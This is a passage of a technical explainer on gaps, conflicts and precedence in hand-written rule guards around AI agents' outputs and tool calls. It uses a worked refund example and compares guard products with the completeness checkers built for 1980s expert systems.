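# Gaps and conflicts in hand-written rule guards around AI outputs

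## Rule guards, and what counts as a gap or a conflict

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Organisations use these models to answer customers, draft documents and write software. Many also let the model act by writing requests in a fixed format, such as to look up an order or refund $40, which ordinary software called a *tool* carries out. Engineers call a model that works this way an *agent*.

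A *rule guard* is a set of hand-written if-then rules that assigns a decision to each model output or action, such as allow, refuse or send to a person. However good the model is, the rules can have a gap, where no rule covers a case that comes up, or a conflict, where two rules give different decisions on the same case. Researchers at Stanford defined both faults in 1982 while building a program to advise cancer doctors, and their definitions need only small changes to fit the guards that companies sell today.

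### Where a rule guard sits

Organisations rarely run a language model without safeguards. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes several: lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained to detect harmful content, and sometimes a second model that judges the first one's answers. If the model can use tools or execute code, a monitor may also check each action and stop the model. The classifiers and the judging model are *learned guards*, because their verdicts come from training or instructions. The phrase lists are *rule guards*, and so are monitors that apply fixed rules.

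A guard on text checks the model's answer before it reaches the user, while a guard on actions checks a tool call before the tool runs. Amazon's announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a typical guard on actions, in which a gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and checks each request against stored rules. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guards whose rules change during use, uses the term *event* for one output or proposed action that the guard has to decide on, so the term covers both kinds of guard.

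The simplest rule guard is a list of banned phrases. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, an operator can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in users' messages and the model's answers. When it finds one, it either substitutes a prepared message or only reports the match. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes a similar list that can match whole words, any mention, or a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters such as sixteen digits in a row. After a match, the agent can give a fixed reply, hand the conversation to another agent, or generate a new reply under special instructions. These lists need few resources and behave predictably, but they test only wording. For example, a shop's ban on "money-back guarantee" will miss an answer that promises a full refund.

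A format check tests the shape of an output. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline assistant whose guard rejects every output except a message to the user or a tool call that fits the airline's specification. Badly formed calls are common enough to justify a separate category, at least with small models. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five compact models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Their guard stopped 1,702 calls, 551 of which had an unknown tool, a missing field, a malformed value or some similar defect. Nearly all of the 551 came from telecom agents that tried to use tools belonging to the customer's own device.

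A permission rule, which is closer to what most people would call a policy, sets who may do what, and with which values. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a tool that pays refunds. The rule, written in AWS's open-source language Cedar, permits the payment when the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. It consists of an effect (permit or forbid), a statement of which user, action and resource it applies to, and a condition on the details of the request.

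Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has three kinds of permission rules. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The surrounding program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows.

### Why organisations choose fixed rules

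Rule guards are attractive mainly because a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same facts every time. Learned guards are probabilistic, so they may treat two near-identical refunds differently. Hong and colleagues argue for rule guards on the grounds that they let an organisation rule out certain violations. In their tests on τ²-bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 (newer models have since overtaken both) cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%, but did not eliminate such runs. The benchmark's airline agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place, because only an instruction in the prompt prohibited it. A check in front of the cancellation tool can prevent this, provided the flight records are correct.

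Fixed rules are also fast. Nguyen and colleagues measured about 0.25 milliseconds to evaluate a rule with three conditions, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. Rules are also easier to audit than a classifier, because an auditor can learn why a refund failed by reading the rule that stopped it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service logs every decision so that security and compliance teams can audit it.

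Hong and colleagues examined the requirements for the customer-service agents of τ²-bench, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and that 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The rest included demands about tone, bans on invented information and instructions that call for common sense, such as offering compensation only to a customer who explicitly asks for it. The share ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, and a language model had drafted the medical requirements for the study. The 74% is therefore a rough guide to what organisations would find in their own policies.

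The drawback of rule guards is upkeep. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends simple deterministic measures such as blocklists and length limits, but warns that large rule sets become unwieldy and are costly or error-prone to update. It gives refund approval as an example of a task that requires judgement about exceptions. For large refunds, it advises involving a person until the agent has proved reliable.

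"The same verdict on the same facts" also depends on how the guard gets its facts. A rule tests *fields*, which are properties of the event such as an amount or a recipient. A refund call already has the amount in a labelled slot, but a *parser* has to extract it from a free-text answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe each event with eight fields, including the actor, data, recipient and purpose. Some values come straight from the record of the agent's actions, and a small language model fills in others from free text, marking any it cannot determine as "unknown". Because that model can make mistakes, they promise identical verdicts only when the parsed field values are identical.

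### The resemblance to expert systems

Rule guards work much like the *expert systems* of the 1970s and 1980s, which imitated a specialist's judgement by working through if-then rules that engineers had written with the specialist's help. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. XCON put together computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and eventually had about 2,500 rules. ONCOCIN, also from Stanford, advised doctors on patients in experimental cancer treatment. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, includes one of ONCOCIN's rules. For drugs in two named chemotherapy combinations, if the patient is starting the first cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts do not call for a lower dose, then the dose is 75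 percent of the previous one. AWS's rule for John has the same structure, with a customer instead of a patient and a refund instead of a dose.

The errors also have similar causes. Suwa and colleagues point out that the expert's knowledge may be incomplete or inconsistent, that an expert who does not understand computers and an engineer who does not know the field may misunderstand each other, and that people make typing errors. A company's compliance officer and software engineer are in much the same position.

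Guards differ from expert systems in ways that mostly make them easier to analyse. Expert systems often chained their rules, so that the conclusion of one became a condition of another. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of methods for checking such programs, Preece gives the example of one rule that every professor has a doctorate and another that everyone with a doctorate is a graduate. A checker has to combine the two to find that every professor is a graduate. In AWS's guard, no rule depends on another, so a single table of field values can show every overlap. Guards can also be small. Sankar and colleagues covered 43 tools with 45 rules.

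However, ONCOCIN gave its conclusions to a doctor, who treated the patient, whereas a guard's verdict takes effect at once. The cases also come from a new source, since a generative model now proposes the actions that the rules check.

### Rule, scope, gap, conflict and redundancy

The definitions need only a little notation. Write E for the set of all events that can occur. A *rule* r is a pair: a condition, and a decision d(r). "If the item is final-sale, refuse" is a rule, with "the item is final-sale" as its condition and "refuse" as its decision. The *scope* of a rule is the set of events that meet its condition:

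Scope(r) = { e ∈ E : e meets the condition of r }

A rule's scope may differ from what its author intended. In AWS's refund example, the plain-English requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the Cedar rule tests whether the amount is below 500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but falls outside the rule's scope. This guard refuses whatever no rule permits, so John cannot pay that refund.

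A *gap* is what lies outside every scope. For a guard with rules r₁ to rₙ, the uncovered events are

E ∖ ( Scope(r₁) ∪ Scope(r₂) ∪ … ∪ Scope(rₙ) )

No rule applies to any event in this set. Nguyen and colleagues say that the policy *abstains* on such an event. The guard then gives its *default*, the decision it uses when no rule applies.

Two rules r and s are in *conflict* when they have different decisions and at least one event falls under both:

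d(r) ≠ d(s) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) ≠ ∅

They are *redundant* when they overlap in the same way but agree:

d(r) = d(s) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) ≠ ∅

Rule s *subsumes* rule r if the scope of r lies wholly inside the scope of s and both rules give the same decision. Deleting r would then change nothing.

Suwa and colleagues, who compare rules two at a time, define redundancy this way. Preece defines it more strictly, calling a rule redundant only if the system would reach the same conclusions without it in every possible case. Two rules that partly overlap, each also covering cases the other doesn't, are redundant under the older definition but not under Preece's.

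Checking every possible event is impractical, because an amount alone can take thousands of values. It is enough to divide each field's values into groups that the rules treat the same way. If the only amounts in the rules are $100 and $500, refunds of $120 and $480 meet the same conditions on amount, so they belong to the same group. A *cell* is a combination of one group from each field. A gap is a cell that can occur but that no rule covers, and a conflict is a cell in which two rules apply and give different decisions.

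A combination of values counts as a gap only if it can occur. Suwa and colleagues note that some combinations have no meaning in a given field, and Preece leaves it to domain experts to declare which situations are impossible. Without this knowledge, a count of gaps will include combinations that no event can produce.

Preece uses the word *anomaly* for patterns that deserve examination but may turn out to be intentional or harmless. Suwa and colleagues, however, regard conflict as the only one of their three kinds of inconsistency that is sure to be a true error. That claim seems too strong for many present-day guards. In Claude Code, an author can allow a family of commands and deny one member of it, knowing that the deny rule will win. The two rules conflict by definition, but this is a normal way to write an exception. It relies on *precedence*, a convention that picks a winner when several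 rules apply. Whether a conflict is a fault therefore depends on whether the author foresaw the overlap and wanted the result that precedence gives.

### An example with twelve cells

Suppose a shop has an assistant model that talks to customers and proposes refunds. The shop's guard tests three fields. The amount is up to $100, above $100 and up to $500, or above $500. The purchase is up to 30 days old or older. The item is ordinary or final-sale. Three bands, two ages and two kinds of item make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. The shop has written four rules:

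- R1: up to $100 and up to 30 days old, allow.
- R2: final-sale, refuse.
- R3: above $500, send to a person.
- R4: older than 30 days and ordinary, refuse.

Each looks sensible when read alone. The table applies all four to every cell.

| Cell | Amount | Age of purchase | Item | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $100 | up to 30 days | ordinary | R1 | allow |
| 2 | up to $100 | up to 30 days | final-sale | R1, R2 | **conflict**: allow or refuse |
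| 3 | up to $100 | older | ordinary | R4 | refuse |
| 4 | up to $100 | older | final-sale | R2 | refuse |
| 5 | $100 to $500 | up to 30 days | ordinary | none | **gap** |
| 6 | $100 to $500 | up to 30 days | final-sale | R2 | refuse |
| 7 | $100 to $500 | older | ordinary | R4 | refuse |
| 8 | $100 to $500 | older | final-sale | R2 | refuse |
| 9 | above $500 | up to 30 days | ordinary | R3 | send to a person |
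| 10 | above $500 | up to 30 days | final-sale | R2, R3 | **conflict**: refuse or send to a person |
| 11 | above $500 | older | ordinary | R3, R4 | **conflict**: send to a person or refuse |
| 12 | above $500 | older | final-sale | R2, R3 | **conflict**: refuse or send to a person |

Seven cells get exactly one decision, four hold a conflict and one is a gap.

The gap exists because whoever wrote the rules thought about small refunds, which the model can handle, and very large ones, which need a person, but not about refunds in between, such as one for a $200 jacket returned after two weeks. The four rules don't imply what the shop would want in that case, so someone at the shop has to choose.

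The conflicts have a more regular cause. When each rule joins its conditions with "and", two rules can apply to the same case unless they require incompatible values of the same field. R1 and R3 can't both apply because one requires an amount up to $100 and the other an amount above $500. R1 and R4 require incompatible purchase ages, and R2 and R4 require incompatible items. The other three pairs (R1 with R2, R2 with R3, R3 with R4) have no field in common, and each produces a conflict. Rules about different subjects, perhaps written by different departments, normally overlap unless somebody adds exceptions.

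The four conflicts differ in seriousness. In cell 2, the customer with a final-sale item gets either up to $100 back or nothing. In cells 10, 11 and 12, neither rule gives an automatic refund. The choice is between a flat refusal and a few minutes of an employee's time, and it may still matter to a customer who has spent $800.

The count depends on which cases can occur. If the shop never sells final-sale items above $500, cells 10 and 12 are impossible, so two of the four conflicts disappear without any change to the rules.

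The four rules contain no redundancy. R2 and R4 both refuse refunds, but R4 applies only to ordinary items. Without the word "ordinary" in R4, both rules would refuse refunds on old final-sale purchases, in cells 4, 8 and 12. Preece would still not call either rule redundant, because each would cover some cells that the other doesn't. Suwa and colleagues would report the overlap, because problems start when someone changes one of two overlapping rules but not the other. For example, if the shop lifted its ban on final-sale refunds and deleted R2, the broader R4 would still refuse refunds on older final-sale items, and staff might take a while to find the cause.

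Some problems do not show up in such a table. For example, a refund call without a purchase date belongs to none of the twelve cells. Guards differ in how they treat missing values. In Claude Code, a rule about a particular parameter never matches a call that omits it. The guard that Sankar and colleagues built treats missing data as an error and blocks the call. A format check can catch calls with missing values early.

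A cell with a single decision can still hold the wrong one, because the definitions concern only whether the rules cover the cells and agree with one another. R4 refuses an ordinary kettle that stops working on day 31, though many shops would want to pay for it. "Faulty" is not one of the three fields, so the table has no separate cell for broken kettles and shows neither a gap nor a conflict.

The number of cells that are gaps is a poor guide to how many customers are affected. A shop would notice the *uncovered rate*, the share of actual events that fall into gaps, which depends on what the model proposes and what people buy. Here one cell in twelve is a gap, or about 8%, but a shop that sells nothing above $100 would never reach that cell (cell 5). A clothes shop where most purchases cost between $100 and $500 and most returns come within a month might reach it dozens of times a day.

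## What a guard does when no rule applies or two rules disagree

A running guard has to do something in every cell of the shop's table. A request to return the $200 jacket falls into the table's one gap, but the guard must still pay, refuse or hand the request to someone else. It must also answer a customer with a $60 final-sale scarf, although R1 and R2 disagree about that case. The guard's default decides the first case, and the precedence between its rules decides the second. Software often ships with both already set, so the person who wrote the rules may never have looked at either.

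### When no rule applies

Some guards allow whatever the rules don't mention. Lists of banned phrases have to work this way, because nobody could list every acceptable sentence. By default, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for a library that checks agents' actions, also allows any action that matches no rule. Its first worked example forbids the agent from executing code and allows everything else.

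Other guards, such as AWS's, refuse. The documentation for Cedar, AWS's rule language, says this makes the rules easier to read, because people can work out what the rules allow from what is written without thinking about what is absent.

A guard can also abstain and leave the decision to a fallback. In XACML, a standard for controlling access to company data and systems, one program evaluates the rules and another enforces the result (OASIS, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*, 2017). If no rule applies, the first program returns "NotApplicable" and the second decides what to do. A "deny-biased" enforcer refuses access, a "permit-biased" one allows it, and the standard does not define what the basic kind does. A rule can fail to match merely because a request writes the same thing in an unexpected form, so OASIS strongly advises against treating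 NotApplicable as permission in open systems.

OMG, a standards body, publishes Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for writing business decisions as tables. When no rule matches, a DMN table returns its default output, or null if it has none, and the program that called the table must handle the null. Trisotech, which sells DMN software, notes that the standard permits tables with gaps but advises authors to treat them as mistakes.

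A guard can have several fallbacks that run in order. Microsoft's engine queries any external rule engines the operator has registered, in turn, before it applies the default. In Claude Code, what happens to an unmatched call depends mostly on the session's permission mode. Claude Code generally asks the user in manual mode, while a classifier reviews actions in auto mode. Anthropic also lets developers who build their own agents supply a function that decides any calls still undecided at the end.

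A guard can fall back on asking a person only if someone is there to answer. Google's *Policy engine*, which describes the rules for its Gemini command-line agent, treats "ask the user" as a denial when the agent runs unattended. If a developer leaves the agent running overnight, the guard will deny actions she would have approved at her desk.

A default can make gaps hard to see. OMG notes that the last rule in a first-match table is often a catch-all. Once the shop's list ends with "otherwise, refuse", it covers every cell, even though nobody at the shop has thought any more about the jacket. Cedar returns the rules that determined each decision. That list is empty when Cedar denies a request because nothing matched, so an operator who logs it can count those denials separately from the ones a written rule caused.

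### When two rules disagree

DMN and XACML both have settings that leave the author to resolve conflicts between rules. A DMN table has a "hit policy", a letter in the corner that shows how to treat overlapping rules. The default, Unique, forbids overlaps, so the shop's table would be invalid until somebody rewrote it. Another hit policy, Any, allows overlaps if the rules agree and leaves the result undefined if they don't. XACML has a similar option, "only-one-applicable", for groups of rules, which it calls policies. If two policies apply to one request, this option returns "Indeterminate", which XACML also uses for errors.

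Most guards choose one of the conflicting rules instead, and the simplest way is to take the first match in the list. With the rules in the order R1 to R4, the guard allows the refund in cell 2, because R1 comes before R2. It refuses in cells 10 and 12, where R2 comes before R3, and sends cell 11 to a person. OMG acknowledges that this policy is common but does not consider it good practice, because the meaning of the table depends on the order of its rows and such tables are hard to check by hand.

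Numbered priority ranks rules by an assigned number instead of their position, and the matching rule with the highest number applies. This is the default in Microsoft's engine. Every rule starts at zero, and the specification gives no tie-break for equal numbers, so a shop that never set priorities would have to test the software to learn what happens in cell 2. DMN's Priority policy ranks the decisions rather than the rules, so the shop could put "send to a person" first, "refuse" second and "allow" last.

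Letting the most specific rule win fits how people tend to write rules, with a general rule and then its exceptions, but the result depends on how "more specific" is defined. If it means that one rule's scope lies inside the other's, the convention settles none of the shop's conflicts, because no scope in the table contains another. If it means having more conditions, R1 and R4 (two conditions each) beat R2 and R3 (one each), which settles cells 2 and 11 but leaves ties in 10 and 12. Microsoft's version ranks a rule for a single agent above one for an organisation unit, a team or everyone, and breaks ties by priority number.

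Under the last convention, a rule that refuses overrides any rule that doesn't. Its name in XACML is "deny-overrides", and Cedar and Claude Code both use it. Every conflict in the refund table includes a rule that refuses, so all four cells become refusals.

| Convention | Cell 2 | Cell 10 | Cell 11 | Cell 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match, R1 to R4 | allow | refuse | person | refuse |
| Ranked decisions: person, refuse, allow | refuse | person | person | person |
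| More conditions wins | allow | tie | refuse | tie |
| Refusal wins | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Under first match, the guard approves a refund for a final-sale scarf that the shop says it won't take back. Under refusal-wins, it refuses a customer who spent $800, although R3 is there so that an employee can review large refunds. Ranking the decisions produces the results the shop's owner would probably have wanted, but only because somebody chose that ranking with these rules in mind.

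A convention for resolving conflicts doesn't decide the jacket in cell 5, where no rule applies, so an author has to choose the default separately. Two of XACML's algorithms combine these choices in ways that are easy to misread. "Deny-unless-permit" is less strict than it sounds. It refuses the jacket but pays for the scarf in cell 2 despite R2, because a single permit is enough. "Permit-unless-deny" refuses the scarf and pays for the jacket.

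The software that reads the rules determines which ones take precedence, so the same rules can produce different verdicts in another product. Suppose an author allows all commands of the version-control program git and adds a rule to ask before git uploads anything. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so it asks. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for that company's agent software as deny, allow, ask, so an equivalent pair of rules lets the upload run there. Defaults also differ between products. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an add-on that brings Microsoft's toolkit to another agent framework and refuses anything that no rule matches.

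Translating one policy for several tools can still leave gaps. TanStack, a software project, offers a library that converts a single policy into the settings of several coding agents. It skips any rule that the target can't express and prints a warning. With a default of "allow", Grok Build and Codex don't enforce the policy's list of forbidden commands at all. Conflicts can also be resolved in opposite ways within a single product. In Claude Code, according to a University of Vermont guide, an administrator's deny rule is absolute for the built-in file tools, but in the sandbox around shell commands, permission to read a file overrides a ban on reading it.

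### When a fact is missing

A refusal can take precedence only if the refusing rule matches. Suppose a refund request for $60 arrives two weeks after the purchase, with the item type missing. The request includes the amount and date that R1 requires, so R1 allows the refund. R2 depends on whether the item is final-sale. Under Microsoft's specification, a condition on a missing field counts as false, so R2 doesn't apply and the shop pays. In Cedar, reading a missing value causes an error, and Cedar skips rules with errors, so the shop pays there too.

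XACML lets an author mark a field as required, so a rule that reads the field returns an error if it is missing. Under deny-overrides, if a rule that could refuse the request returns an error and another rule permits it, the result is Indeterminate instead of Permit. A deny-biased enforcer then refuses the request.

Cedar's designers considered a similar approach, denying every request that triggers an error in any rule. They rejected it because an application that works well with 100 rules might start to refuse everything when somebody adds a faulty 101st. That would disrupt a shop, but its staff would notice. If a refusing rule is skipped because of an error on one kind of request, the problem could go unnoticed for months. Cedar does report the faulty rules along with its decision, so an application can refuse in such cases if its developers remember to check for them.

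Facts are often missing during a conversation. An assistant may learn the amount and date several messages before it learns what the customer bought. Wijngaard raised this problem with OMG in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, for decision tables that run on information as it arrives. A lower rule may produce an answer while a rule above it still lacks a value, and the answer can change when that value arrives. By then, a guard may have already let the refund go out.

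### What refusing by default costs

AWS calls Cedar's behaviour "safe by default", and in one sense it is, because no money leaves the shop unless somebody wrote a rule that allows it. Gaps in the rules still matter, because Cedar refuses any request that the author forgot to permit, including requests from people the organisation would have been glad to serve.

Whether this is a good trade depends on two costs and one proportion. Let q be the share of events in a gap that the organisation would have approved if it had thought about them. Let F be the cost of wrongly refusing one event and A the cost of wrongly allowing one. Per event in the gap, refusing by default costs q × F on average, and allowing costs (1 − q) × A. Refusing is cheaper when

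q × F < (1 − q) × A

This example uses invented but plausible numbers for the shop. The shop would accept nine in ten of the returns in cell 5. A wrongful refusal loses $50 of future business, and a wrongful payment loses $200. Refusing by default then costs an average of $45 per request, and paying by default costs $20. If an employee can decide correctly for $5 worth of time, passing the request on is the least expensive option, and refusing, the "safe" setting, is the most expensive. If the requests were more suspicious and the shop would accept only half, refusing would cost $25 and paying would cost $100.

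In medicine, A can be far larger. When Suwa and colleagues checked part of ONCOCIN, they found that it had no rule for the dose of the drug Cytoxan in one chemotherapy combination when the blood counts called for a lower dose, the patient was in the first treatment cycle, and this was not the first cycle after significant radiation. If a guard used those rules to check doses proposed by a language model and allowed by default, an unreduced dose might reach a patient whose blood counts were already poor. Refusing is plainly better, although the doctor then gets no advice and has to work out the dose from the treatment plan. That is tolerable in a staffed clinic, but if nobody picks up the refused case, the patient's treatment is delayed.

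The refusals would also fall unevenly, on the patients who most needed an adjusted dose. ONCOCIN lacked a rule for a second combination in the same set, and it too concerned patients whose counts called for a reduction. Gaps probably often occur in unusual cases like these, since rule writers think of the ordinary ones first.

The formula leaves out one argument for refusal, which is that mistakes are easier to discover when they annoy someone. A customer who is wrongly denied $200 may complain, while one who wrongly receives it almost certainly won't. Over time, a shop that refuses by default should therefore learn more about the gaps in its rules, although some customers will shop elsewhere instead of complaining.

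Sending open cases to a person avoids both kinds of error only as long as that person pays attention. Lecture slides from UT Austin on coding agent permissions warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people click through approval requests. To reduce the number of requests, Claude Code lets the user answer many of them with "yes, and don't ask again", and for commands it saves that answer as an allow rule for later sessions. Each saved answer permanently closes part of a gap, but the person giving it is usually in the middle of something else.

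### How precedence hides a conflict

Suppose the shop uses first match and notices the jacket. An employee fixes the gap by raising the limit in R1 from $100 to $500, so cell 5 now gets an "allow". But R1 now also covers cell 6, final-sale items between $100 and $500 bought in the last month. Previously, only R2 applied there, and the guard refused. R1 comes first in the list, so the shop starts refunding final-sale coats. R2 hasn't changed, so anyone who reads it will still believe that final-sale items are not refundable.

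R1 and R2 conflicted in cell 2 from the start. The conflict did little harm while at most $100 per refund was at stake, and it didn't look like a fault because precedence let the guard give one answer each time without raising an error. The logs would not have helped much in finding it either. Microsoft's engine, for example, stops evaluating a list of rules at the first match, so it never tests the later rule that would have disagreed. But its specification requires a record of genuine conflicts when the engine compares decisions from several policies.

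Reordering rules can do the same damage without changing their text. Four rules can be arranged in 24 orders. The verdicts in the refund table depend on whether R1 comes before R2, R2 before R3, and R3 before R4. These three conditions can vary independently, so the 24 orders produce eight different guards. An employee who moves the refusals to the top to tidy the list changes what customers get. In a Packt book on decision tables, the author warns that with hundreds of rules, moving one slightly up or down could greatly change behaviour.

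Refusal-wins removes this danger. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decisions do not depend on the order in which it evaluates the rules. Refusal-wins would also have kept cell 6 a refusal after the employee's edit to R1. But it hides conflicts in which an allow rule has no effect. Suppose the shop adds a rule that allows refunds on faulty final-sale items. R2 still refuses all final-sale items, so the new rule never changes an answer. Similarly, according to Claude Code's documentation, if an author denies all commands for managing AWS and then allows one harmless listing command, the denial still blocks it. The author has to narrow the denial instead.

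### Precedence as a way to write exceptions

Rule writers often make rules overlap on purpose, because precedence lets them write exceptions concisely. TanStack recommends this for coding agents and gives the example of an agent that may fetch pages from anywhere except one internal address.

Letting refusals take precedence saves more work as the rule set grows. Suppose a company has ten permit rules and five prohibitions that apply across all of them. Without precedence, each permit rule needs five extra conditions to exclude the prohibited cases, or fifty in total. Adding a sixth prohibition means editing all ten rules, and somebody will probably miss one. With precedence, it means adding one rule. Cedar's designers also point out that a forbid rule always blocks what it describes, so a reviewer can understand it without knowing any of the permit rules, including any added later.

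This is a strong reply, and it seems right for broad prohibitions, but it has two limits. The first is that an exception depends on labels that may change. OASIS describes a company where everyone in the engineering department except secretaries may edit source code. The department merges with another that calls the same job "administrative assistant", and the new assistants can then edit the code. The shop would have the same trouble if it bought a competitor that labels final-sale goods "clearance". OASIS recommends care with such exceptions and prefers to define separate groups from the outset where feasible.

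The second limit is that a convention applies to every overlap, including those nobody planned. The shop may well have meant its final-sale ban as an exception to R1, in which case refusing the scarf in cell 2 is correct. It is less likely that anyone anticipated the return of an ordinary $800 purchase after six weeks (cell 11), but refusal-wins applies there too.

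## How a program finds missing and conflicting rules

A careful reader can find an overlap like the one in cell 11 by hand when there are only four rules, but forty rules make 780 pairs to compare. Gaps are harder to notice than conflicts because a missing rule isn't on the page. In *static checking*, a program searches for both by examining the rules without running the guard.

### Listing every combination

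The checker that Suwa and colleagues wrote for ONCOCIN works by filling in a table much like the shop's. It first sorts the rules into groups that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy combination. For each group, it then:

1. collects every field that the rules test;
2. lists every combination of values of those fields, with the result that each rule gives;
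3. marks the combinations in which rules disagree, rules repeat each other, or no rule applies.

The published example concerns the dose of Cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. Seven rules test three fields. One field is whether the blood counts allow a full dose or require a lower one. The other two are the number of the current treatment cycle and the number of cycles since significant radiation. Both are whole numbers, but the only number in the rules is 1, so the program divides each field into "1" and "other". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of values.

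| Combination | Blood counts | Treatment cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | good | 1 | 1 | 80, 76 (default) | |
| C2 | low | 1 | 1 | 667, 67 | **redundant** |
| C3 | good | 1 | other | 76 (default) | |
| C4 | low | 1 | other | none | **missing** |
| C5 | good | other | 1 | 82, 76 (default) | |
| C6 | low | other | 1 | 600, 69 | **conflict** |
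| C7 | good | other | other | 76 (default) | |
| C8 | low | other | other | none | **missing** |

In C6, rule 600 gives 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69 reduces the dose further because of the low counts. Rule 600 is probably wrong, because it gives the same dose as rule 82, which is for patients with good counts. The two rules in C2 give the same dose. C4 and C8 are the two gaps from earlier. The program can draft a rule for C4 with all the conditions filled in, but it leaves the dose blank for the expert.

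Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses in C1, but the program reports no conflict. ONCOCIN tries its normal rules first and uses default rules, such as rule 76, only if all the normal ones fail, so rules 80 and 76 can never both set the dose. Rules 600 and 69 are both normal rules, and neither ranks above the other. A checker therefore has to account for the precedence the running system will use.

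Default rules also count as coverage, so they can hide gaps just as a catch-all does. Rule 76, the only rule for C3 and C7, raises the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre, which may be reasonable when blood counts are good. But if somebody deleted its condition on blood counts, it would apply to all eight combinations. Both "missing" marks would disappear, and patients in C4 and C8 would get an increased dose when they needed a reduced one.

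Another of the published tables may show a milder version of this problem. Two rules cut the dose of the drug DTIC when white-cell counts are low, to 25% for counts from 1,500 to 2,000 and to 50% for somewhat higher counts. In all other cases, the default dose is 100%. The checker found no problems, although the table by itself gives a full dose to patients with counts below 1,500, who have the fewest white cells. Other rules in ONCOCIN may well have postponed their treatment, but the checker examines each table separately.

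Comparing rules two at a time takes little computation, since n rules make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Listing combinations of field values can take far more, because twenty yes-or-no fields make about a million rows and thirty make about a billion. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, point out that listing combinations was feasible for ONCOCIN because its rules already came in small groups. Two of their own systems, with about 150 and 500 rules, would not divide this way because over 90% of the rules set the same field. A guard is an extreme case, since all its rules set the same field, the decision. Grouping the rules by tool can help instead, because a rule about refunds and a rule about changing an address never apply to the same call.

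Lockheed's checker, CHECK, avoids the long list. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes it as a tool to help find gaps that both the expert and the engineer had overlooked. CHECK compares rules in pairs, and its main test for gaps looks for field values that appear in no rule. It would catch the gap in the refund table, where no rule mentions amounts between $100 and $500. But if the shop added a rule that sends old final-sale purchases in that range to a person, every value would appear in some rule and the warning would go away, although the $200 jacket would still have no rule. By Preece and colleagues' account, CHECK also reports a conflict only if two rules have identical conditions, so it would find none of the shop's four conflicts.

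### Rules that feed other rules

Many expert systems chain their rules, and a guard can too. A shop might have one rule that labels customers "trusted" after ten purchases and another that allows trusted customers larger refunds. A table for the second rule has a column for "trusted" but doesn't show who gets the label, so a conflict that depends on both rules may not appear in it.

Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, dealt with this by tracing every conclusion back to the facts that users supply. The program, KB-Reducer, computes the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. It starts with the rules that test only inputs and then works up through the rules that depend on them. Preece and colleagues illustrate this with five rules about a university:

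- A member who is enrolled is a student.
- A student without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
- A student with a bachelor's degree is a graduate student.
- Anyone enrolled without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
- A member who teaches is staff.

Users also declare that nobody can be both a student and staff, and that nobody can be enrolled without being a member. KB-Reducer finds that "student" follows from {member, enrolled} by the first rule and "staff" follows from {member, teaches} by the last. It merges the two sets into {member, enrolled, teaches}. No declaration rules out a person who fits all three, so the rules can classify someone as both a student and staff, and KB-Reducer reports a conflict. The mistake may be in the first declaration rather than the rules, since many universities employ teaching assistants. The program also finds that either the second or the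 fourth rule is redundant, because everyone enrolled is a member and therefore a student.

Each input can be true, false, or absent in an input set, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ sets, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg accepted that the method is intractable in the worst case, but argued that this case should rarely arise, because an author would have to write rules that draw all those distinctions. Experience has mostly supported this. KB-Reducer checked a system of 570 rules by generating 35,000 input sets, which took ten hours on a workstation of the time. According to Preece, none of the seven systems that Boeing checked with a later version came near the worst case, though the tool still needed a great deal of computation.

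Lockheed's later checker, EVA, searches in the opposite direction. Its users declare sets of conclusions that must never occur together, such as "male" and "pregnant", and EVA tries to prove all the conclusions in a set. Whenever the proof needs an input, EVA assumes it. If the proof succeeds, the assumed inputs describe a case in which the rules contradict each other. To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules.

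Neither program does much about gaps. KB-Reducer doesn't look for missing rules, and the published descriptions of EVA mention only a search for values that no rule uses.

### COVER's shortcuts

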